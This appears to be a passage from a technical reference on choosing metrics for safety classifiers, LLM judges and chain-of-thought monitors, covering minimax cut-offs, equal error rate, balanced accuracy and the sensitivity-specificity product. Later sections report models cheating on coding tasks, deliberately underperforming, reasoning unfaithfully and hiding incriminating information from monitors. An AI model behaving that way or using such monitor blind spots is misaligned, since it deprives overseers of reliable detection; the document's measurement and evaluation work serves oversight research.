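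Uncertainty about costs is a different problem from uncertainty about prevalence. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) points out that prevalence and cost look interchangeable in the formula, but only the class shares have to add up to 1. Sanchez's claim holds if the builder rescales the loss so that the combined weights on the two classes add up to 1. The score is then a weighted average of TPR and TNR, and its lowest possible value is the smaller of the two. But the rescaled score no longer measures the size of the actual loss.

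### The equal error rate

Biometrics researchers use an equivalent measure, the *equal error rate* (EER). For a speaker verifier, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, the EER is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of matching pairs it rejects equals the share of non-matching pairs it accepts. On a continuous ROC curve, the EER is 1 minus the highest achievable minimum. In the running example, the EER would be 0.15.

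Brümmer and colleagues prove a second guarantee, for a user who knows the prevalence and resets the cut-off to suit it. Suppose the scores are calibrated and the user always picks the cut-off with the fewest errors. Call the resulting error rate E(p). When p rises slightly, the mix of cases changes and the best cut-off moves. Moving the cut-off slightly has no first-order effect on the number of errors, because the cut-off was already the best one. The slope of E(p) is therefore just the miss rate minus the false-positive rate. The curve is concave, with a single peak where the two rates are equal, and its height there is the EER. A user could also ignore the scores and always choose the commoner class, which gives an error rate of min(p, 1−p). Together these give

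E(p) ≤ min(p, 1−p, EER)

*Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026) restates the result with its main condition, that the costs of the two errors are fixed and equal.

The error rate of any fixed classifier, plotted against prevalence, is a straight line that touches the curve E(p) at the prevalence where that classifier is best. At the curve's peak the line is horizontal, so the classifier that is best there has the same error rate at every prevalence. In the running example, the peak is at a prevalence of about 44% to 45%, where cut-off 3 is the most accurate.

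A user may also be far from the worst case that the bound covers. When 1% of prompts are harmful, flagging nothing produces 1 error per 100 prompts, cut-off 1 produces 0.5, and cut-off 3 produces 15. These counts treat a miss as no worse than a false alarm. Few builders of safety classifiers would accept that assumption, but the EER guarantee also depends on it.

The bound can fail if the scores are not calibrated. Brümmer and colleagues tested a conventional verifier on very clean speech, where its EER was about 0.1%. Its actual error rate was far above both the EER and min(p, 1−p), because the calibration did not carry over to that recording quality. A verifier trained on more varied data was much better calibrated on all three test sets.

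### Minimax probability machines

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) considers uncertainty about how each class's features are distributed, rather than the uncertainty about prevalence discussed so far. Its method, the minimax probability machine, assumes that the builder knows only the mean and covariance of each class's features (covariance describes how much the features vary, separately and together). It seeks the boundary with the highest guaranteed accuracy across all distributions with those means and covariances.

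The guarantee comes from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. If a class's mean lies *d* standard deviations from the boundary, on the correct side, at least d²/(1+d²) of the class is on that side, whatever the shape of its distribution. At one standard deviation, the guarantee is 0.50, whereas a normal distribution would have 0.84 of its cases on the correct side. At two, the figures are 0.80 and 0.98. The guaranteed rates can therefore be far below the actual ones.

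The original minimax probability machine guarantees the same accuracy for both classes, so it maximises the minimum of guaranteed sensitivity and specificity. In *Maximizing Sensitivity in Medical Diagnosis Using Biased Minimax Probability Machine*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2006) argue that this is wrong for diagnosis, where missing an illness is usually worse than a false alarm. Their biased version maximises guaranteed sensitivity while holding guaranteed specificity at a preset level. They prefer this to reweighting or resampling the classes because it is hard to predict the sensitivity and specificity that a given weight will produce. Their method did better than three standard classifiers on breast-cancer and heart-disease data.

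### More than two classes

A classifier may also sort cases into more than two classes, such as kinds of harm. *Weighting efficient Accuracy and Minimum Sensitivity for evolving multi-class classifiers* (Sánchez-Monedero, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2011) defines *minimum sensitivity* (MS) as the lowest share of cases labelled correctly in any class. With two classes, this is the minimum of sensitivity and specificity.

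Minimum sensitivity limits accuracy from both sides. Accuracy is the average of the per-class rates, weighted by class share. No rate is below MS, so accuracy cannot be below MS either. If the worst class makes up a share p_w of the cases, the errors in that class alone are p_w·(1−MS) of all cases. That share is at least p\*, the share of the smallest class, so

MS ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − p\*·(1−MS)

The upper limit on accuracy is loose when one class is tiny. One of the paper's datasets has 898 cases in five classes, the smallest with 8 cases, so p\* is 0.0089. A classifier that gets all 8 wrong and everything else right has an accuracy of 0.991 and a minimum sensitivity of 0. In the two-class running example, the accuracy at cut-off 1 equals the upper limit because all the errors fall in the smaller class: 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

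Accuracy and minimum sensitivity (MS) often conflict, so Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues train on a weighted average of the two, (1−λ)·accuracy + λ·MS. No single λ worked for every dataset, and they chose λ by cross-validation from five values between 0 and 1. In the running example, the weighted average is highest at cut-off 1 when λ is below about 0.05, at cut-off 2 when λ is between about 0.05 and 0.375, and at cut-off 3 when λ is above 0.375.

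### Training for the worse class

For a two-class classifier that outputs a score, the easiest way to raise the minimum is to move the cut-off. Training the classifier to maximise the minimum can help when there are several classes, when the classifier outputs only labels, or when a different model would rank cases better near the cut-off where sensitivity equals specificity.

The usual method retrains the classifier repeatedly, each time with more weight on the class that is doing worse. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, use a version that reduces to these steps for two classes:

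1. Give the harmful and benign classes a weight of 0.5 each.
2. Train a classifier to minimise the weighted sum of the two classes' error rates.
3. Measure each class's error rate on held-out data.
4. Multiply each class's weight by exp(γ × its error rate), where γ is a step size, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The weight on the harmful class can be read as a hypothetical prevalence. If the weight is 0.45, the weighted error equals the error rate the classifier would have on traffic that is 45% harmful. Step 4 therefore corresponds to nature's move in the game, because it shifts the hypothetical traffic towards the class with the higher error rate.

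We can illustrate this by choosing among the four example cut-offs instead of training a classifier. With equal weights, cut-off 4 has the lowest weighted error, with a miss rate of 0.03 and a false-positive rate of 0.25. If γ is 1, step 4 lowers the weight on the harmful class from 0.5 to 0.445. Cut-off 3 then has the lowest weighted error, and its two error rates are equal, so the weights stop changing. If γ is 2, the first update lowers the weight too far, and the search switches between cut-offs 2 and 4 for sixteen rounds before it reaches cut-off 3.

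Because of this switching, the theory usually covers an average over all rounds. In *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee for a related method that handles the worst-class error with any number of classes. Each round needs only an ordinary learner that can penalise each kind of error differently. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best possible score is proportional to 1/ε², and the learner's own error adds to the gap. The final classifier picks one round's classifier at random for each case, so it has the drawbacks of any random safety classifier. Wang and colleagues average the rounds' scores in their theory, but found that keeping the last round was enough in practice.

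Large neural networks need two changes, because they can label every training case correctly. Both training error rates are then zero, which leaves no errors for the class weights to correct. Wang and colleagues therefore update the class weights using held-out data. They also build these weights into the training loss as margins, so that the class with the higher weight must outscore the other by a larger amount.

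*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that in such models, the common rule of weighting each class by the inverse of its share does not minimise the worst class's error unless training data are plentiful relative to the size of the model. If the model is too large relative to the data, the smaller class has the higher error rate at every weight.

Wang and colleagues' results on balanced image datasets show how much the method can lower average accuracy. The networks learned directly from the true labels, without the teacher model that the paper also studies.

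| Dataset | Classes | Worst class, ordinary training | Worst class, worst-class training | Average, ordinary training | Average, worst-class training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.5% | 90.1% | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 42.2% | 43.4% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, worst-class training raised the worst class's score by 3.6 points and lowered the average by about 1. On CIFAR-100, it raised the worst class's score by 1.2 points and lowered the average by 3.6. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it beat training for balanced accuracy on both measures (74.8% against 68.5% for the worst class, and 80.3% against 79.9% on average).

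Adjusting a finished model's scores class by class, the many-class equivalent of moving a cut-off, often overfitted the held-out data. On CIFAR-100, it lowered worst-class accuracy from 42.2% to 38.2%. That adjustment involves setting a hundred numbers, whereas a two-class classifier needs only one cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also train for a weighted sum of the two goals, (1−α) times the balanced objective plus α times the worst-class one. In the running example, a mixture of balanced accuracy and the minimum selects cut-off 3 instead of cut-off 4 once α is above 0.09. A small weight on the minimum is enough because cut-off 4's balanced accuracy is only slightly higher.

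### Is the worst case worth preparing for?

Prevalence is not normally chosen to make a classifier perform badly. People who attack an AI system mostly try to get past its classifier by disguising their requests. That lowers sensitivity, and the guarantee holds only if sensitivity stays fixed. An attacker who floods a service with harmful prompts does raise prevalence, but the minimum protects accuracy even when all traffic is harmful, which hardly any service will see.

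On the running test set, moving from cut-off 2 to cut-off 3 catches 15 more harmful prompts and blocks 105 more benign ones, or 7 false alarms for each extra catch. Moving on to cut-off 4 adds 7.5 false alarms per extra catch. Cut-off 3 therefore has the lowest total loss only if a miss is between 7 and 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of prompts were harmful instead of 10%, the first move would add 77 false alarms per extra catch and the second 82.5. A builder who maximises the minimum accepts whatever ratio results, rather than choosing how many false alarms to allow for each extra catch.

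The case for equal rates is stronger when the builder doesn't know the prevalence or how much harm each type of error does. Santos, Felgueiras and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy Measures for Binary Classification Based on a Quantitative Variable*, compared measures for diagnostic tests in simulations and recommend the value at which sensitivity equals specificity, which they call the φ index. But they say that a severe infection can justify favouring sensitivity, and that an expensive treatment or one with serious side effects can justify favouring specificity. Their simulations compared how the measures rank tests, not how much harm the errors do, so they don't show which cut-off a safety classifier should use.

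### Narrower guarantees

A builder who can estimate a range for how common harm is can prepare for the worst case within that range. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* develops a training method for this. Landgrebe and Duin's *Combining Accuracy and Prior Sensitivity for Classifier Design Under Prior Uncertainty* suggests setting the cut-off either for the centre of the range or by the minimax criterion.

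Setting a cut-off this way is simple because a fixed cut-off's accuracy changes linearly with prevalence, so only the two ends of the range need checking. But when the range is limited and misses and false alarms count equally, the resulting classifier can be very lenient. If between 1% and 10% of prompts are harmful, cut-off 1 has the highest worst-case accuracy (0.95) but misses half of the harmful prompts. This rule picks the most accurate cut-off for the top of the range whenever the whole range lies below the worst prevalence of about 44%. The builder therefore also has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

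An alternative is to minimise the highest *regret*, which is the difference between a cut-off's loss and the lowest loss any cut-off could achieve at the same prevalence. In *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (2007), Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro train neural networks to do this. In *Minimax classifiers based on neural networks* (2005), they had trained networks to minimise the highest loss itself.

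The two goals can lead to different cut-offs. The next table shows losses per 1,000 prompts, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 20. It assumes that prevalence is between 1% and 10%. The loss and the regret are each highest at one end of that range.

| Cut-off | Loss at 1% | Loss at 10% | Highest loss | Regret at 1% | Regret at 10% | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 715 | 715 |
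| 2 | 93 | 630 | 630 | 0 | 345 | 345 |
| 3 | 179 | 435 | 435 | 86 | 150 | **150** |
| 4 | 254 | 285 | **285** | 161 | 0 | 161 |

Cut-off 4 has the lowest maximum loss, because losses are greatest when harm is common and cut-off 4 does best there. If the goal is instead to minimise the highest regret, cut-off 3 is narrowly the best choice, because cut-off 4 raises many needless alarms when harm is rare. Regret seems the better measure to minimise here, since a builder cannot avoid losses that occur at every cut-off.

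Landgrebe and Duin add stability as a criterion for choosing between classifiers. In their example, prevalence ranges from 5% to 90%, and two classifiers have almost the same equal error rate (0.057 and 0.052) and almost the same area under the ROC curve. As the operating point follows the prevalence, the first classifier's miss rate changes by up to 47 points and the second's changes far less, so they prefer the second. The difference matters only to users who reset the cut-off when prevalence changes, because a fixed cut-off keeps the same operating point.

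A builder can also keep the minimum but set a separate target for each rate, by maximising

min(TPR − target sensitivity, TNR − target specificity)

A score of 0 or more means the classifier reaches both targets. With targets of 0.70 for sensitivity and 0.95 for specificity, the score selects cut-off 2. With targets of 0.95 and 0.75, it selects cut-off 4. Improving one rate still can't raise the score if the other is further below its target, but the builder now decides how to balance the two.

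### Why speaker recognition uses a cost function

People who evaluate speaker-recognition systems have long had to choose between equal error rates and stated costs. In its 1999 evaluation plan, the US standards institute NIST used a *detection cost function*, a weighted sum of the two error rates. It set the cost of missing the target speaker at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the share of target speakers at 0.01. Because targets were assumed to be rare, one point of false-alarm rate counted as much as 9.9 points of miss rate, even though each miss had ten times the cost. NIST (2016) still used a cost function of the same form as its primary metric.

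ASVspoof, a series of challenges for detecting fake speech, changed over later. Its earlier editions ranked detectors by EER. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe the switch to a detection cost function as the primary metric. They assume that genuine speech is far more common than fake speech in practice, but that accepting a fake is costly. With fake speech as the positive class, they set prevalence at 0.05 and count a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. After rescaling, the cost to minimise is

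miss rate + 1.9 × false-positive rate

Under these assumptions, cut-off 2 would be the best choice in the running example, while the EER corresponds to cut-off 3. Stating a prevalence also keeps the metric from depending on the share of fake recordings in the test set. About 80% of the recordings in the main ASVspoof 5 evaluation set are fake, but the metric scores detectors as if 5% were.

The challenge's primary score uses each detector's best cut-off, chosen using the true labels. A second score uses a fixed cut-off derived from the stated costs and prevalence, which penalises badly calibrated detectors. The organisers still report EER.

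The main argument for keeping EER is that it needs no assumptions about costs or prevalence. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) notes this difference from detection cost and reports both. The *Evaluation Plan* for the 2026 TidyVoice challenge still ranks systems by EER, with detection cost as the secondary metric. Ranking by EER makes sense when comparing systems with many possible uses, since any stated costs would favour some uses over others. For a particular use, Brümmer and colleagues object that costs and prevalence still affect which decisions are best, even when the metric omits them. They are addressing users who fix a false-acceptance rate in advance, but the objection applies just as well to a builder who sets sensitivity equal to specificity.

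## Which metric best picks a judge or monitor for comparing AI models?

A developer may use a classifier as a judge to estimate how often a model breaks a rule and compare that rate with another model's. A *monitor* does similar work on an AI agent, reading its actions or its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When a classifier only measures and doesn't block anything, its false alarms don't inconvenience users, but they can distort the comparison between models.

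### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Suppose a share x of a model's responses are harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so it measures a rate of

TPR·x + FPR·(1−x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·x

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on a second model, the first term cancels when we subtract one measured rate from the other:

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

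Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on this result. The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85 has a J of 0.61, so it turns a true difference of 10 percentage points into a measured difference of 6.1 points. A judge that flags at random has a J of 0 and measures no difference between any two models.

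They illustrate the argument with two pairs of judges from their work at Meta, each pair tested on 1,000 labelled responses. Judges A and B looked for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of their test set. Judges C and D checked whether responses followed a required format, and 20% of their test set was positive. Bold marks the better judge of each pair.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
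|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.68 | **0.81** | **0.76** |
| B | 0.57 | 0.92 | **0.90** | **0.47** | **0.71** | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.83 | **0.37** | **0.64** | **0.61** | **0.25** |
| D | 0.20 | 1.00 | **0.84** | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Collot and colleagues call A and C the correct choices because they have the higher J. Accuracy picks the other judge both times, while F1 and macro-F1 do so only in the first pair. The paper does not cover the minimum of sensitivity and specificity, but that metric picks the same judge as balanced accuracy in both pairs.

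That agreement is partly luck. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.50 and perfect specificity has a J of 0.50, while one with 0.70 for both rates has a J of 0.40. The second judge has the higher minimum, although it shrinks the measured differences between models more. Having equal sensitivity and specificity has no special value when comparing models. The first judge misses half of each model's violations, which halves all the measured rates but leaves the models in the right order.

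### The simulation

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. For each choice, they drew three judges, with sensitivity and false-positive rate each chosen at random between 0 and 1, and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. Each judge labelled a sample of responses from every model, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Separately, they used each metric to pick a judge based on the judges' results on a labelled test set.

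| Metric | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The main text gives the sample sizes as 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples. The appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same table, so it is unclear which sample sizes produced the results. The simulation did not include the minimum of sensitivity and specificity.

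The simulated judges are also unlike real ones. Half of them have a false-positive rate above their sensitivity, which makes them worse than guessing, and a developer would hardly consider such a judge. The models being compared are unusual too, with an average violation rate of about 25%. Collot and colleagues reran the simulation with positives making up as little as 0.5% of the labelled test set, and picking a judge by balanced accuracy still lost the least ranking accuracy. But this changed only the set used to pick a judge, and the appendix describes no run in which all the models being compared rarely misbehave.

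### When harm is rare

With unlimited responses, even a judge with a J of 0.05 would rank two models correctly, provided its error rates were the same on both. A low J is a problem because it shrinks the measured difference between the models, making it harder to tell from sampling noise. The amount of noise also depends on the judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this noise. If a judge flags a share p of n responses, the variance of that share is p(1−p)/n. A developer can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J, a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The correction divides the variance by J², so it enlarges the noise as much as the signal and cannot make up for a signal that is too weak.

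The share p includes false alarms, which make up most of the flags when harm is rare. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 2% and 4%. Judge B measures

0.08 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0898 and 0.08 + 0.49 × 0.04 = 0.0996

a difference of 0.0098. The variance of one verdict is 0.0898 × 0.9102 = 0.0817 for the first model and 0.0996 × 0.9004 = 0.0897 for the second. The square root of their average is 0.293, so the signal-to-noise ratio per response is 0.0098/0.293 = 0.0335. This calculation is this reference's own, not Collot and colleagues', and the table repeats it for all four judges.

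| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate when the true rate is 2% | 16.2% | 9.0% | 2.95% | 0.4% |
| Measured rate when the true rate is 4% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Measured difference | 0.0122 | 0.0098 | 0.0045 | 0.0040 |
| Noise per response | 0.374 | 0.293 | 0.175 | 0.077 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.0326 | **0.0335** | 0.0257 | **0.0518** |
| Responses per model for a gap of two standard errors | 7,500 | 7,100 | 12,100 | 3,000 |

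Judge B, which balanced accuracy rejects, needs only about 5% fewer responses than judge A to separate the models, and that advantage disappears once the models' violation rates are above roughly 6%. In the second pair, judge D needs only a quarter as many responses as judge C because it never raises a false alarm, and it remains the better choice until the rates reach about 62%. Choosing by balanced accuracy would therefore reject the more efficient judge even at 20% prevalence, the rate in the set on which Collot and colleagues tested the metric.

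Accuracy prefers B and D, but it isn't a safe substitute, because at these rates it would rank a judge that flags nothing above both A and B. A better metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient, calculated at the violation rate expected in the models rather than at the prevalence of the test set. For a small difference between models, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to J/√(p(1−p)), which is the same as this coefficient apart from a factor shared by every judge. At a violation rate of 3%, the coefficient is 0.28 for judge A and 0.29 for B, and 0.22 for C and 0.44 for D. Balanced accuracy is still useful because it doesn't require an estimate of how often the models misbehave, and it picks the same judge when false alarms add similar noise for every candidate.

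However, Judge D would be a poor source for the absolute rate. It finds only a fifth of the positives, so a developer who did not know this would underestimate every model's rate by a factor of five. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, with a similar sensitivity of about 0.2. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the Rogan–Gladen formula had nothing to correct. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge gives no information about the true rate unless people label some cases independently.

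### OpenAI's product of the two rates

Choosing a judge means comparing classifiers on the same material. The reverse problem is to keep the monitor fixed and compare how well it can read different AI models. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) addresses this problem. It defines *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Monitorability depends on both what the model reveals and what the monitor can understand. For example, a model that reasons in French is unmonitorable by a monitor that cannot read French.

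Models misbehave at different rates, so Guan and colleagues wanted a metric that doesn't depend on prevalence, which rules out accuracy and F1. They chose sensitivity × specificity, which they call g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. They give two examples of F1 failing. If a monitor flags everything on a test where almost every case is positive, its F1 is close to 1 but the product is 0. If a monitor's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99, its F1 falls steeply as misbehaviour becomes rarer, while the product stays at 0.98.

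*CoT monitorability*, a blog post defending the choice, applies the second example to five models that misbehave between 1% and 90% of the time. It gives an F1 of 0.33 for the model that misbehaves least, but its own formula gives 0.66:

2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 1.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0198 / 0.0298 = 0.66

The monitor gets an F1 of 0.99 on the model that misbehaves 90% of the time. The error exaggerates the drop in F1, but the argument holds because F1 still makes the safest model look the hardest to monitor.

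Balanced accuracy and the minimum also ignore prevalence, so this requirement alone is not a reason to prefer the product. According to the blog post, any symmetrical combination of the two rates would work. Guan and colleagues square the geometric mean because the result penalises failures more sharply and is easier to interpret. Their monitors often have a specificity near 1, which makes the product close to the sensitivity.

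Squaring the geometric mean can change which of two models has the higher average over several tests, although it cannot change which scores higher on a single test. If one model has geometric means of 1.00 and 0.50 on two tests and another has 0.76 on both, the second has the higher average (0.76 against 0.75). After squaring, the first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.58). Averaging the squares therefore favours the model with one very poor result, even though squaring is meant to penalise poor results more sharply.

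Guan and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random monitor. A monitor that flips a fair coin gets this score (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), and it is the highest that random flagging can reach. A monitor that flags a random tenth of cases scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Monitors that are better than chance can also score below 0.25, as judge C (0.24) and judge D (0.20) do, and D is the best of the four at separating models that rarely misbehave. Balanced accuracy has a fixed chance level, because every random monitor scores 0.5 on it however often it flags.

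### 0.64 and 1.00, or 0.80 and 0.80?

*CoT monitorability* also raises an objection to the product of sensitivity and specificity. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 1.00 scores 0.64, the same as a monitor with 0.80 for both. The first monitor misses 36% of misbehaviour, which could be unacceptable in a safety-critical setting even though it never raises a false alarm.

The minimum ranks the second monitor higher, at 0.80 against 0.64 for the first. Balanced accuracy ranks the first higher, at 0.82 against 0.80. But the minimum would also give 0.64 to a monitor with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.64, which misses nothing. It penalises imbalance in either direction, whereas the blog post's complaint is about misses. A developer who worries mainly about misses needs to set a required sensitivity or weight misses more heavily.

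The monitor that the objection rejects is much better for comparing models. With true rates of 2% and 4%, its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.093, compared with 0.029 for the monitor with equal rates, so it needs about a tenth as many responses. If the monitor had to catch each dangerous action as it happened, the equal-rates monitor's extra 16 points of sensitivity might well be worth the false alarms.

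Guan and colleagues themselves say that sensitivity matters most in safety-critical uses once false positives are not too common. In line with that advice, OpenAI's system card for its April 2026 model GPT-5.5 reports only sensitivity for the monitor that looks for misbehaviour in the company's internal coding agents. One result was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as fairly severe.

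For monitorability, the same system card reports the product of sensitivity and specificity alongside the two separate rates, which show where a change in the product came from. GPT-5.5 scored worse than earlier models on two tests involving medical questions. On one, specificity fell, which OpenAI attributes to the monitor mistaking an answer the model had merely considered for its final answer. On the other, sensitivity fell. The model discussed a patient's self-diagnosis warily and did not visibly rely on it, yet became more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer. OpenAI attributes this drop to less faithful reasoning by GPT-5.5.

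### Later uses of the product

Other researchers soon adopted the metric. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) used it to follow monitorability during training. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) used it to compare models before and after training them to reason more briefly, and found that the training mostly preserved monitorability. *OwlSight* (2026) sets each monitor's cut-off by balanced accuracy and then reports the product, although the two metrics can favour different cut-offs.

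In some studies, the product of sensitivity and specificity adds little information beyond sensitivity alone. *Value Leakage* (2026) found specificity at or near 1 for every model, so differences in the product mostly reflected sensitivity. Guan and colleagues' *process evaluations*, which check whether a monitor can identify the method behind a correct answer, have no well-defined negatives, so they set specificity to 1. A monitor that always answered yes would then get a perfect score, and they check for this with a separate set of hand-written negatives. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) follows the MonitorBench benchmark in using a score based on sensitivity alone, which has the same weakness.

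The opposite problem arises when there are very few negatives. One condition of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) had only 15 negatives of one kind, and the monitor flagged them all. The product and the minimum would both have been 0, but with the specificity from a similar condition, the product would have been 0.82. The researchers chose not to report the product.

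### When nobody knows which cases are positive

In another group of tests, *intervention evaluations*, researchers run a prompt many times with and without an added element, such as a hint that the answer is D, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model. The true labels are partly unknown because a model that answers D after seeing the hint might have answered D anyway.

In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85 = 71% of the hinted answers. They give a monitor a sensitivity score of 1 if it flags at least that share, and a proportionally lower score if it flags fewer. A monitor that flags 60% gets 0.60/0.71 = 0.85. For specificity, they take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint, because successes on easy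 cases could otherwise mask failures on harder ones.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this adjusted sensitivity is an upper bound, because it assumes that the monitor's flags fall, as far as possible, on answers that the hint really caused. If the flags fall on the other answers first, the monitor in the example catches only (0.60 + 0.71 − 1)/0.71 = 0.43 of the answers that the hint caused. Its true sensitivity could therefore be anything from 0.43 to 0.85. Fu and colleagues say that Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds on 20 October 2026.

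The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to explain how hints affected its reasoning, its score on one set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound but fell by 6.22 under the lower bound. An improvement under both bounds is more convincing, though they caution that it still doesn't prove that the true detection rate rose.

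Chance can also make a hint look effective when it isn't. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released code for the metric and a filter for such cases. For each prompt, the filter uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint has a clear effect and calculates the score only from the remaining runs. On a test of deliberate underperformance, one model had seemed to become less monitorable late in training, but with the filter, too few prompts showed a clear effect to justify any score at that stage. However, different models respond to different hints, so the filter may keep different prompts for each model and make their scores harder to compare.

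### Does a judge err equally often on every model?

Collot and colleagues' formula holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both models. They list this assumption as a limitation, noting that language models sometimes favour responses from their own family. Monitorability research casts doubt on the assumption more generally, because it studies how a fixed monitor's error rates vary from model to model. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a monitor that relies on that reasoning would probably miss more of Astra's misbehaviour.

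When harm is rare, a small difference in a judge's false-positive rate between two models can hide or reverse a real difference in their rates of harm. In the example with true rates of 2% and 4%, judge B measures 9.0% and 10.0% if its false-positive rate is 8% on both models. If its false-positive rate is 7% on the worse model only, it measures 9.0% for both. If that rate is 6%, it measures 8.0% for the worse model, which then appears safer. Collecting more responses would not correct the error, and would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

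Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows such a reversal on real data. Two judges marked answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known correct answers. The answers came from two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler compared the judges' estimates of the difference in accuracy with the true difference. The last four columns give Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction uses one set of error rates for both models. The separate correction, PPI++, uses labelled answers from each model.

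| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw estimate | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

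In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges scored it much lower. The judge Gemma 4 had a J of only 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, so it was less reliable on the model from its own family. The shared correction increased the error because it divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the two models along with the true difference. The separate correction ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated the gap.

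The maths results show that a judge can have similar values of J on two models and still compare them wrongly. Gemma 4's J differed by only 0.03 between the two models, yet its verdicts showed a clear difference where there was almost none. J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge can have the same J on both models while being stricter with one of them.

Fiedler agrees with Collot and colleagues that J is the right metric for selecting a judge, but recommends measuring J, sensitivity and specificity separately on each model before trusting a comparison. That requires labelled responses from every model, which removes much of the labelling work a shared judge is meant to save. If the judge's error rates differ between models, a higher average balanced accuracy doesn't remove the bias, and a judge whose score is lower but varies less across models may rank them more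 reliably.

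## What goes wrong when the test set is small or the tuning is automatic?

Sensitivity and specificity measured on a test set are estimates that would differ slightly on another sample of prompts. If harmful cases are few, a cut-off or candidate can score highest by chance. An automatic search makes this worse because it tries many candidates and keeps the ones whose scores were raised by chance.

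### Sampling error

If a classifier's true rate on a class is p and the test set holds n independent cases of that class, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n). Balanced accuracy averages two rates measured on separate cases, so its standard error is half the square root of the two squared errors added together. At cut-off 3 in the running example, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, the standard errors are:

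| Metric | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100 harmful | 0.036 |
| Specificity | 900 benign | 0.012 |
| Balanced accuracy | all 1,000 | 0.019 |

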